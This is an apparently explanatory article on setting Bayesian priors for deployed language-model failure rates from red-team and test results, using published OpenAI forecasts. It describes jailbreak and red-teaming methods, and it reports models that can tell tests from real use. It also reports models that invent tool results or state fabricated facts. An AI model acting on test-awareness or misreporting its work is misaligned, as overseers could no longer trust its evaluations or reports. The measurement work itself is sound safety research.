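# Using red-team and evaluation failure rates to set priors on deployed AI behavior

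## Test failures, deployed failures and prior distributions

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each new model for harmful behavior before releasing it. Suppose a red team (people who deliberately try to provoke bad output) gets harassing text from a new model on 21% of its prompts. Before release, someone has to estimate how often ordinary users will get such text. The rate is almost certainly far from 21%, but the tests provide most of the available evidence. The estimator therefore has to use the 21% to work out a range of plausible rates for ordinary use and assign a probability to each.

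The 21% is a *test failure rate*, the share of test prompts or attempts that produced a defined failure before release. People care about the *deployed failure rate*, the share of real-use units (such as assistant turns, which are single replies from the model) in which the same failure occurs over a stated period. The *prior* is the probability distribution someone holds for the deployed failure rate before any deployment data arrive.

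Test and deployed failure rates can differ by a factor of several hundred. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives a harassment failure rate of 21% on Challenging Prompts, a test set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports a measured rate of 63.4 such failures per 100,000 turns, or about 0.06%, once the model was in use. Neither number is a mistake, and the gap is partly due to where the prompts came from.

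### Where the two rates come from

Red-teaming began as a search for vulnerabilities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe its drift from qualitative work on which attacks succeed and how, toward a single number, the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. The attackers can be people or other models, and the better ones adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attackers that probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy over several turns. Very few ordinary users put in that much effort.

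A test suite is more static because it is a fixed list of prompts that a developer can rerun on the next model, with a judge marking each reply pass or fail. The prompts are often chosen because they are hard. OpenAI built Challenging Prompts around cases where its existing models were still falling short, and warned in the GPT-5.4 card that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The Astra card repeats the warning six months later.

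If prompts are chosen because one model failed on them, that model will score very badly on them, and its successor will score better partly because nobody chose the prompts to target the successor's weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Two older models refuse less often on that set, which the company says is expected because the prompts were written to beat earlier models.

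Nobody selects the prompts in real traffic, and most have nothing to do with harassment. Suppose, for illustration, that one real turn in 500 resembles the red team's prompts, and that the model fails on 21% of those, as it did in the test, and on one in 10,000 of all other turns. The deployed failure rate is then 0.002 × 0.21 + 0.998 × 0.0001, or about 52 failures per 100,000 turns. This is about 400 times lower than the test rate, even though the model responds to any given prompt the same way in both settings.

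Statisticians call it *distribution shift* when someone measures a rate on cases from one distribution and wants to apply it to cases from another. The most obvious shift is in the *prompt mix*, the proportions in which different kinds of prompt occur. A finished product also adds filters and monitors that are missing from tests of the model alone, which is why OpenAI expected fewer violations in production than its model-level estimates implied. The model may also recognize that it is being tested and act differently, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked. It may also behave better when it can tell, but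 the result doesn't establish that.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk the "evaluation gap". Hard prompts push the test failure rate above the deployed rate, but evaluation awareness could push it below. Tests can also miss rare failures because they cover far fewer queries than deployments do. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that might handle billions of queries a day, and gives the example of a jailbreak that looks useless over thousands of attempts and then works after a million. Even a low failure rate can produce many failures at that scale. At a rate of 63.4 per 100,000 turns, a hypothetical service with 100 million turns a day would produce about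 63,000 harassing replies daily.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics handles problems like this by combining a prior with a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown rate. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution that the analyst should hold after seeing the data.

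Suppose an analyst assigns prior probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% to deployed failure rates of 10, 50 and 250 per 100,000 turns. After release, a colleague grades 5,000 randomly chosen turns and finds 2 failures.

| Possible rate (per 100,000 turns) | Prior | Likelihood of 2 failures in 5,000 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.0758 | 0.0227 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.2566 | 0.1283 | 85% |
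| 250 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.04% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.151, gives the last column. A rate of 250 would have meant 12 or 13 failures in the sample, so finding 2 nearly rules it out. The data are much less decisive between the lower two rates, shifting the odds toward 50 by a factor of only 3.4.

If the true rate were 1,000 per 100,000, the analyst could never find out, because a rate with a prior probability of zero has a posterior probability of zero whatever the data. Priors used in practice therefore spread some probability over every possible rate, and two families of curves are convenient for this.

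### Pseudo-counts: the beta and gamma distributions

The *beta distribution* covers proportions, which run from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its density at a failure rate *p* is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b). It is handy because updating it takes only addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the analyst then sees *r* failures in *n* independent trials, the posterior is Beta(a+r, b+n−r), with the failures added to *a* and the successes to *b*.

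So *a* and *b* act like counts of failures and successes from an earlier experiment, whether or not anyone ran one. Statisticians call them pseudo-counts. A Beta(2, 3998) prior has a mean of 0.05% and carries about as much information as 2 failures in 4,000 turns. Observing 3 failures in 2,000 real turns updates it to Beta(5, 5995), with a mean of 0.083%. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this update to language models, with a separate beta distribution for each prompt in a fixed set. They run each prompt several times because a model's replies vary between runs.

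Some failures don't occur in separate trials. An agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, might delete the wrong file twice in one session and then not again for a month. The natural measure of such failures is a rate per hour or per 100,000 turns, and the *gamma distribution* is a suitable prior for it. With parameters *k* and *t*, its density at a rate λ is proportional to λ^(k−1) × e^(−tλ), and its mean is k/t. *k* acts like a count of failures and *t* like the amount of use in which they occurred. Another *r* failures in a further amount of use *T* give a posterior with parameters k+r and t+T. In the previous example, 2 failures in 4,000 turns plus 3 in 2,000 again make 5 in 6,000, or 83 per 100,000. When failures are rare, the two families give almost identical results, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

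A gamma prior's standard deviation divided by its mean is 1/√k, where k is the number of failures the prior is worth, so its width relative to its mean depends only on failures. A prior worth 4 failures is uncertain by about 50% of its mean, and one worth 100 failures by about 10%, however many uneventful turns went into either. This is why a prior's strength is measured by its *prior weight in failures*, the number of observed deployment failures that would carry as much information as the prior.

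When there is no earlier count, a common starting point is the *Jeffreys prior*, which for a proportion is Beta(½, ½), equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success to the data. After *K* failures in *N* trials, the posterior mean is (K+½)/(N+1). Williams and colleagues use this formula to keep estimated rates from being exactly zero, since a forecast of zero breaks any score based on ratios or logarithms. They prefer it to the older choice of adding one failure and one success because it adds half as much. For 0 failures in 1,000 prompts, the half-counts give 0.05% and the whole counts give 0.10%, a twofold difference that comes entirely from the choice of prior. For 210 failures in 1,000, they give 21.03% and 21.06%, a negligible difference.

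The Jeffreys prior puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%, so on its own it would be a bizarre description of a chatbot's deployed failure rate. It works as a weak starting point to update with the test counts.

### Where to center the prior, and how wide to make it

Suppose the red team's 21% came from 210 failures in 1,000 prompts, and those counts are used directly as a Beta(210, 790) prior for the deployed failure rate. If the true rate is 63.4 per 100,000, the posterior mean will stay more than twice the true rate until someone has graded about 330,000 real turns. It takes that many because the prior has the weight of 210 observed failures, and 330,000 real turns would contain about 209.

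That prior has two faults. The first is its center of 21%, which can be corrected by multiplying it by a *conversion factor*, the deployed failure rate divided by the test failure rate for the same kind of failure. For GPT-5.4 and harassment, the factor was about 1/330, but it may be different elsewhere. For a gender bias test in the same system card, OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic and simply divided the result by 10.

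Suppose the analyst settles on 1/300, which moves the center to 70 failures per 100,000 turns. If the prior keeps its weight of 210 failures, it now puts 95% of its probability between roughly 61 and 80. That range is too narrow. This second fault is easier to miss because the center looks sensible. The 210 failures are good evidence about how the model handles the red team's prompts, but they aren't evidence about whether the right conversion factor is 1/100, 1/300 or 1/1,000.

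Running more tests does not reduce the error that remains after conversion. The *transfer spread* is the standard deviation of that error on the natural-log scale. The table uses a transfer spread of 1 for illustration, so an error of one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7. It keeps the test failure rate at 21% and the conversion factor at 1/300, and varies only the number of prompts.

| Test prompts | 95% range, test failure rate | 95% range, deployed failure rate (per 100,000 turns) |
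|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.0% to 29.0% | 9.5 to 515 |
| 1,000 | 18.5% to 23.5% | 9.8 to 499 |
| 10,000 | 20.2% to 21.8% | 9.9 to 497 |
| 100,000 | 20.7% to 21.3% | 9.9 to 497 |

Using a thousand times as many prompts narrows the interval in the middle column from 16 percentage points to about half a point, but barely changes the one in the right-hand column. This is because the sampling and transfer errors combine on the log scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, and even with 100 prompts the sampling error is only 0.19, compared with a transfer spread of 1. A gamma distribution with a log-scale spread of 1 has a prior weight of about 1.4 failures, so the red team's 210 failures would count about as much as one or two failures from real use.

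Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of measurement theory. A larger sample reduces sampling variation, which is a problem of reliability, but if a test systematically measures the wrong quantity, which is a problem of validity, a larger sample only makes the estimate of that quantity more precise. They discuss comparing attack success rates between systems or attack methods, but the argument also applies to comparing a test with real use. An analyst using the method of Longjohn and colleagues could rerun each prompt a million times and learn its failure probability almost exactly, but the results would cover only those prompts.

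Overcorrecting has a price as well. A prior that runs from one failure in a million turns to one in ten is hard to fault and useless for deciding anything. The width has to come from evidence about how far converted test results have missed in the past, or from a defensible choice of *discount weight*, a number between 0 and 1 that scales down the test data before they enter the prior. The work goes in this order:

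1. Define the failure, the unit of use and the period, and restate the test results in those terms.
2. Check how closely earlier test results tracked the deployed rates that followed.
3. Reweight the test results to the prompt mix of real traffic.
4. Estimate a conversion factor from earlier releases, and center the prior with it.
5. Set the width, and choose a shape that gives way if deployment data disagree.
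6. Where tests found no failures or numbers are missing, fill the gap, if need be by *structured elicitation*, a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability estimates.
7. Try the whole method on a release whose deployed failure rates are already known.

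## Defining the failure rate and reading the test results

A prior needs a target that two people could measure separately and agree on. "GPT-5.4's harassment rate" is too vague because it doesn't specify what counts as harassment, the unit of measurement, the product and weeks covered, or who does the grading. Williams and colleagues specified all of these for their forecasts. Their rates are failures per 100,000 assistant turns in ChatGPT between March 12 and 26, 2026, as labeled by another model, GPT-5 Thinking, following fixed instructions. They excluded business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from outside developers' applications. A company building its own product on GPT-5.4 would therefore need a different target.

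The dates matter because, across the failure categories studied, the median variation within a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to system prompts and other adjustments during deployment may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

### What counts as a failure

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, shows how much depends on the definition. The method, borrowed from stress testing in electronics, is to send a model the same prompt many times and count the bad replies. Broadwater took 90 prompts from the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety benchmark, five in each of 18 risk categories, and tested four models. In the main run each model answered every prompt 100 times, giving 9,000 replies per model. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then labeled each reply as safe,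 harmful, gibberish or a "non-refusal", meaning that it didn't explicitly turn down a harmful request. For two of the models, Broadwater counted failures in three ways:

| Replies counted as failures | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful or non-refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Harmful, non-refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Every row covers the same replies, but with a different definition of failure. Gemma looks 11 times worse than GPT-OSS under the middle definition and 2.5 times worse under the broadest, because Gemma's extra failures are non-refusals and most of GPT-OSS's are gibberish. A developer who worries about people getting dangerous instructions should use the top row, while one who runs a customer service bot might care about gibberish too.

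Test results can also mislead if the prompts don't fit the definition of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful "political activities" prompts from an earlier jailbreak study against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. A model that answers all ten gets a 100% failure rate, even though only one answer clearly violates the policy.

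### Turns, conversations and users

Suppose 2,000 people each have five conversations in a week, each with ten assistant turns, and 60 of the 100,000 turns are failures. The failure rate per turn is 0.06%, but the rates per conversation and per person depend on how the failures are spread across conversations and people.

| Where the 60 failures fall | Per turn | Per conversation | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
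| 60 conversations, 60 users | 0.06% | 0.60% | 3.0% |
| 12 conversations, 4 users | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.2% |

A rate can depend on whether it is counted per message or per user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users, a sevenfold difference. Those figures describe what users write, not what the model gets wrong, but anyone quoting a failure rate also has to choose between the two counts.

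If every turn had the same independent failure probability *p*, a conversation of *m* turns would contain a failure with probability 1 − (1−p)^m. That gives 0.60% here, matching the first row. The formula gives too high a figure when failures cluster in the same conversations. It can give too low a figure when *p* comes from short conversations and is applied to long ones, because safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, as OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges. Measuring the rate directly in the unit of interest is safer.

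For agents, the natural unit for a failure rate is often the whole task. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per tool call comes to about 3% per task over 300 independent calls. On social media, the natural unit is a view, since one post can get a million views or none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the share of views at Pinterest that went to violating content. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so the number of turns is a reasonable proxy for exposure.

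### What each kind of test estimates

Four quite different numbers all get reported as failure rates.

| Test | What the number estimates | What can raise it with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive red team | Share of goals these attackers reach within their budget | More attempts, better attackers |
| Fixed prompt list | Average failure probability over that list | A harder list |
| Repeated samples of one prompt | Failure probability of that prompt | Different sampling settings |
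| Sampled traffic | Share of real turns that fail | A change in what users ask |

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of attack *goals* that succeeded, and researchers allow different numbers of attempts per goal. One study they reanalyze reported 89% for a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another, GCG, on the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation got 392 replies per goal and was scored on the best one, while GCG got only one reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392).

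An average success rate over repeated tries isn't enough to calculate the rate per attempt, because some prompts may work more often than others. Suppose that a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, averaged over 100 prompts. The success rate after 49 tries is still 20% if 20 of the prompts always work and 80 never do, but it is over 99.9% if every prompt works 20% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, left the single-attempt rate near 20% over most of the range, but it gave more prompts a small chance of working, and the rate over 49 tries rose.

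An adaptive red team's prompts aren't a sample from any population, because each prompt depends on the previous answer and the attacker typically stops on success. With twice the time, the same attackers would probably reach more of the same goals. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to state a distribution of goals, a criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. The success rate then estimates how often attackers of that kind reach goals of that kind, but it still isn't a failure rate over a population of prompts.

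A fixed list of prompts doesn't change between tests, but its average failure rate depends on how its author weighted the topics, usually unintentionally. Broadwater's list has five prompts each for fraud and warfare, so the two count equally in the average, regardless of how often users ask about them.

### When 5,000 samples are worth 288 trials

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 50 times each and gets 250 failures in 5,000 replies, or 5%. The replies aren't independent, because a prompt that has produced one bad reply is more likely than the others to produce another. The 95% confidence interval for 5,000 independent trials, 4.4% to 5.6%, therefore doesn't apply.

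A simple model gives each prompt its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. With Beta(0.1, 1.9) the average is 5%, about 69% of prompts fail less than 1% of the time, and about 2% fail more than half the time. The correlation between two replies to the same prompt, usually written ρ, is 1/(a+b+1), which here is 1/3. For *M* prompts with *n* replies each and an average failure rate μ, the variance of the measured rate is

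μ(1−μ)/(Mn) × [1 + (n−1)ρ].

The first part is the variance for *Mn* independent trials, and the bracket, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is the factor by which clustering increases that variance. Dividing the number of replies by the bracket gives the effective number of trials, which is 5,000 / (1 + 49/3), or 288. The 95% range becomes roughly 2.5% to 7.5%, and the 250 failures provide as much information as about 14 failures in independent trials.

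| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Total replies | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 288 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 299 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

However many replies the tester collects, 100 prompts provide no more information than 100/ρ independent trials, or 300. The tester can calculate the correct standard error without knowing ρ by finding the failure rate for each prompt and dividing the standard deviation of those 100 rates by √100. Here, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points.

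All of this applies if the 100 prompts represent a wider population of similar ones. If the tester cares only about these 100, differences between prompts no longer add uncertainty, and the effective number of trials is 5,000/(1−ρ), or 7,500. A prior for deployment concerns the wider population, so it needs the smaller figure of 288, before any allowance for how real traffic differs from the test prompts.

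Longjohn and colleagues answer the narrower question. In one case study, a judge model compared replies from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 80 questions, with up to 50 runs per question. The 95% interval for GPT-4o mini's win rate, averaged over those questions, was 51% to 53%. Even 4,000 independent trials, the most that 50 runs of each question could provide, would have given a wider interval of about three points.

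In their other case study, Longjohn and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each with an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here is". Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, it refused 98. They then switched to random sampling and ran each prompt 10 or 50 times, starting from the Jeffreys prior. With 50 runs per prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94. Repeated sampling thus revealed about four prompts, missed by the greedy run, that the model usually refuses but sometimes answers.

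Ten runs per prompt left considerable uncertainty. Even a prompt with ten refusals out of ten has only a 69% posterior probability of clearing the 95% threshold, compared with 98% for 50 out of 50. To save money, the team also tried choosing each next prompt by how much another reply would reduce the uncertainty. This helped with the 80 questions but made no significant difference for refusals, where nearly all the prompts produced similar results.

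### Multiplying a test rate by query volume

Broadwater converts test failure rates into operational risk by multiplying them by the number of queries. Gemma's 19.5% rate gives 19,504 expected failures per 100,000 queries.

The paper describes this as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries, but the calculation doesn't require independence. The expected total is the sum of the individual probabilities whether or not the failures are correlated, and correlation only makes the total more variable. The multiplication does require that the average incoming query be as likely to cause a failure as the average test prompt. Broadwater says that the estimates are conditional on the tested "operational profile", but that profile is 90 deliberately risky benchmark prompts, and most real queries are nothing like them.

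Williams and colleagues published figures that allow a direct check of the multiplication, for GPT-5.4 on Challenging Prompts:

| Failure | Test rate | Test rate × 100,000 | Measured in use, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 16,900 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 6,700 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0 | 11.4 |

The first product is too high by a factor of about 1,200 and the second by about 60, while the third is too low. The products are also in the wrong order, since sexual content was eight times as common as violence in real use. Challenging Prompts is a harsher selection than AIR-BENCH in some respects, so the errors for Broadwater's models could be smaller. But there is no reason to expect them to disappear, and correcting for the prompt mix is a separate step.

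Broadwater's comparison of shallow and deep testing is also odd. With three replies per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 on the benchmark's scale, and the paper presents the 19.5% failure rate as a risk that such shallow testing misses. But an average over three replies per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100. Harmful replies score 0 and non-refusals score 0.5, so the long run's rates of 5.36% harmful replies and 14.14% non-refusals imply a score of about 0.88 at any depth. The gap is too big to be chance, so the two phases probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the grading. Deeper testing does reveal which prompts fail occasionally, and for all four models the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer run.

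### Grader errors when failures are rare

Almost all of these rates come from automated graders, which make two kinds of error. If a grader catches a share *r* of true failures (its recall) and wrongly flags a share *f* of good replies (its false positive rate), then a true failure rate θ shows up as

measured rate = rθ + f(1−θ).

Take a grader that would look excellent in most papers, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

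| True failures per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 18,900 | 79 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The grader's false positives hardly matter on a hard test set, but in real traffic they can be most of what it flags. This is why Dobi and colleagues tune their labeling prompts mainly to reduce false positives. Using the same grader before and after release doesn't cancel this error. If the true failure rates are 21% in testing and 10 per 100,000 in use, the true conversion factor is 1/2,100, but this grader's results would give about 1/174, which is 12 times too large.

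A low measured failure rate limits how high *f* can be. Williams and colleagues measured 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, so their grader can't have wrongly flagged more than about 4 good replies in 100,000. We can't tell from the rate whether the replies it flagged were real failures.

The standard fix, the Rogan–Gladen correction, rearranges the formula to θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it using error rates estimated from a calibration set with human labels. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, *f* must be known very precisely. If people check 10,000 good replies and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10, the 95% range for *f* is about 0.05% to 0.18%. A measured rate of 109 per 100,000 could then reflect anywhere from zero to 68 true failures. Broadwater's manual audit covered 100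 replies, so even if it had found no errors, a false positive rate of about 2% would still have been quite possible. An error that size is tolerable when the failure rate is 19.5%, but it is far too large for measuring a rate of 0.06%.

Having people review the flagged replies usually takes less work. In the bottom row of the table, they would read 109 replies per 100,000, confirm 9 as failures, and divide 9 by the recall. An error in the recall then changes the estimate only in proportion. If the grader catches 45% of failures instead of 90%, the true rate is 20 per 100,000 instead of 10.

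Recall can be much worse than that. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judged conversations with transaction agents, and a reported defect rate of 10% implied a true rate of 29% to 56%. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, and no formula can recover a true rate from that result without human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small.

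A calibration set from an older model may not carry over to a new one either, because graders make different mistakes on different models' writing. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge, which reversed the order. Human labels don't settle every case. In OpenAI's mental health work, clinicians rating the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Those were hard cases, as most disputed failures will be.

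Williams and colleagues deal with this by forecasting the grader's output, and say their rates come from fixed procedures that may be imperfect. Once the same grader has run on real traffic, this kind of forecast can be scored exactly. An estimate of the rate of actual harm also has to account for the grader's error, so its prior should be wider.

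## How well tests have predicted deployed failure rates

To judge how far to trust a test result, an analyst needs to compare earlier forecasts with actual outcomes. Such comparisons are rare because a developer has to write down a forecast, release the model, run the same grader on real traffic, and publish both numbers. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4 and reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. Their method predicted deployed failure rates better than OpenAI's hard test set did, but no better than assuming the new model would fail as often as the old one.

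### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, *deployment simulation*, uses real conversations in place of test prompts. To forecast GPT-5.4's failures while GPT-5.2 was still in use, the procedure was:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, keeping everything up to each message and discarding the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply, in a setup that imitates the real product.
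3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category of failure, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on GPT-5.4's real replies and compare.

Each simulation covers a single reply, so it misses any effect GPT-5.4's answer would have had on the user's next message. The team saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. One advantage over a hard test set is that simulated and real replies fail at similar rates, so the grader's false positives should affect both rates about equally.

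The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5.4's deployed failure rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 turns. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about one in 200,000 messages as the lowest failure rate the method can measure.

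Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was Challenging Prompts, which covers nine of the harmful-content categories. They used its scores to predict whether each failure would become more or less common, and converted the scores into rates with a curve fitted to earlier models. The second was to use the previous model's deployed failure rate as the prediction, which requires no testing.

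### Predicting which failures would rise or fall

Nine categories and three changes of model give 27 changes in deployed failure rate to predict. In 13 of them, the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Extremism accounts for much of that gap. None of the models failed any extremism prompt in the test set, so the test gave no sign of whether the deployed rate would rise or fall, yet that rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Williams and colleagues counted these three ties as misses, which seems fair, since a developer relying on the test would have learned nothing. Of the other ten changes, the test set predicted seven correctly and the other method nine. The two disagreed only twice, both times about help with violent wrongdoing. Both missed the rise in sexual content from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000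 turns when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1.

For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than chance. Neither method is much use for telling whether a failure will become 20% more common.

A fixed test set can also show a change that isn't real. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the failure rate on challenging hate prompts rises from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the grader was penalizing GPT-5.5 for translating text with disallowed content, even though the company's policies permit such translations.

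### The previous model's rate is hard to beat

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and deployed rates was 0.91 on the log scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are far more common than others in every model, and any forecast that reflects those differences will correlate well with the deployed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

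Williams and colleagues' main preregistered test was more demanding. They scored each category's forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed number of failures if the forecast were exactly right, so lower scores are better. They then averaged the differences between the scores for simulation and for the previous model's rates across categories. To get a p-value, they flipped the signs of these differences in every possible combination and counted how often the average favored simulation at least as much as the real one did. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

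This score gives far more weight to common failures than to rare ones, so a few categories decide the result. In the "fabricated facts" category, where a model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise, simulation forecast 127 failures per 100,000 turns. The deployed rate was 322, closer to GPT-5.2's earlier rate of 268. If this category were excluded, the average would have favored simulation. But simulation also benefited from the category for lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a jump from 65 to about 200 per 100,000, and it would have looked much worse without it. The result depends too heavily on one or two categories to settle which method is better, though it does show that simulation has no large, consistent advantage over simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

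Williams and colleagues report that simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasizes the larger changes because they matter most for the decision to release a model, which is true, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. The split also puts the old rate at a disadvantage, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category of the first group.

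It may be better to use simulation to adjust the previous model's deployed rate than to replace it. The simulated harassment rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, against deployed rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's deployed rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. This works when the simulation is off by about the same factor for both models, which is why OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares one simulation with another. That condition doesn't always hold, and for sexual content the adjustment makes the forecast worse.

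### How the registered forecasts changed

The GPT-5.4 forecasts behind these results were made partly after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, more than three weeks after the measurement period had ended. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they couldn't have influenced the new forecasts. The categories, scoring rule and statistical tests stayed the same.

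After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes that had made simulation look better by comparison. A programming error had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts worse, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team corrected both mistakes and published the results at every stage.

| Forecasts | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
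|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered April 20, outcomes not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say nobody should treat it as confirmatory. Registering an analysis in advance keeps researchers from choosing, even unconsciously, the version that gives the result they want. They lose that protection once they change the analysis after seeing the outcomes, even if the change is an honest correction that makes their own method look worse. The margin is also tiny. Of the 512 ways to flip the signs of the nine categories, 24 favored simulation at least as much as the real data did, and 26 would have put the p-value above 0.05.

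The March 6 forecasts most closely match the position of someone setting a prior before release. They show no statistically significant advantage over either alternative. The April forecasts are better evidence of how well the improved simulation can predict the behavior of later models, if the improvements weren't specific to GPT-5.4.

### Prompts, environment and calculator hacking

A simulated rate can miss the deployed rate because users have started asking for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product faithfully. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies to its *own* real conversations. Call the original forecast F, the rate in this second simulation S, and the deployed failure rate D. Then

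ln(F/D) = ln(F/S) + ln(S/D).

F and S come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so the first term on the right reflects only the change in conversations. S and D come from the same model and conversations, so the second term reflects the environment. The terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel. If the change in conversations raises the forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the environment halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

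The environment caused the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a developer that can replay recent traffic from the same product, because what people asked ChatGPT changed too little between the winter and March to ruin the forecasts. But a developer can't infer from this how much error to expect after launching a new product or adding a tool that changes what people ask for.

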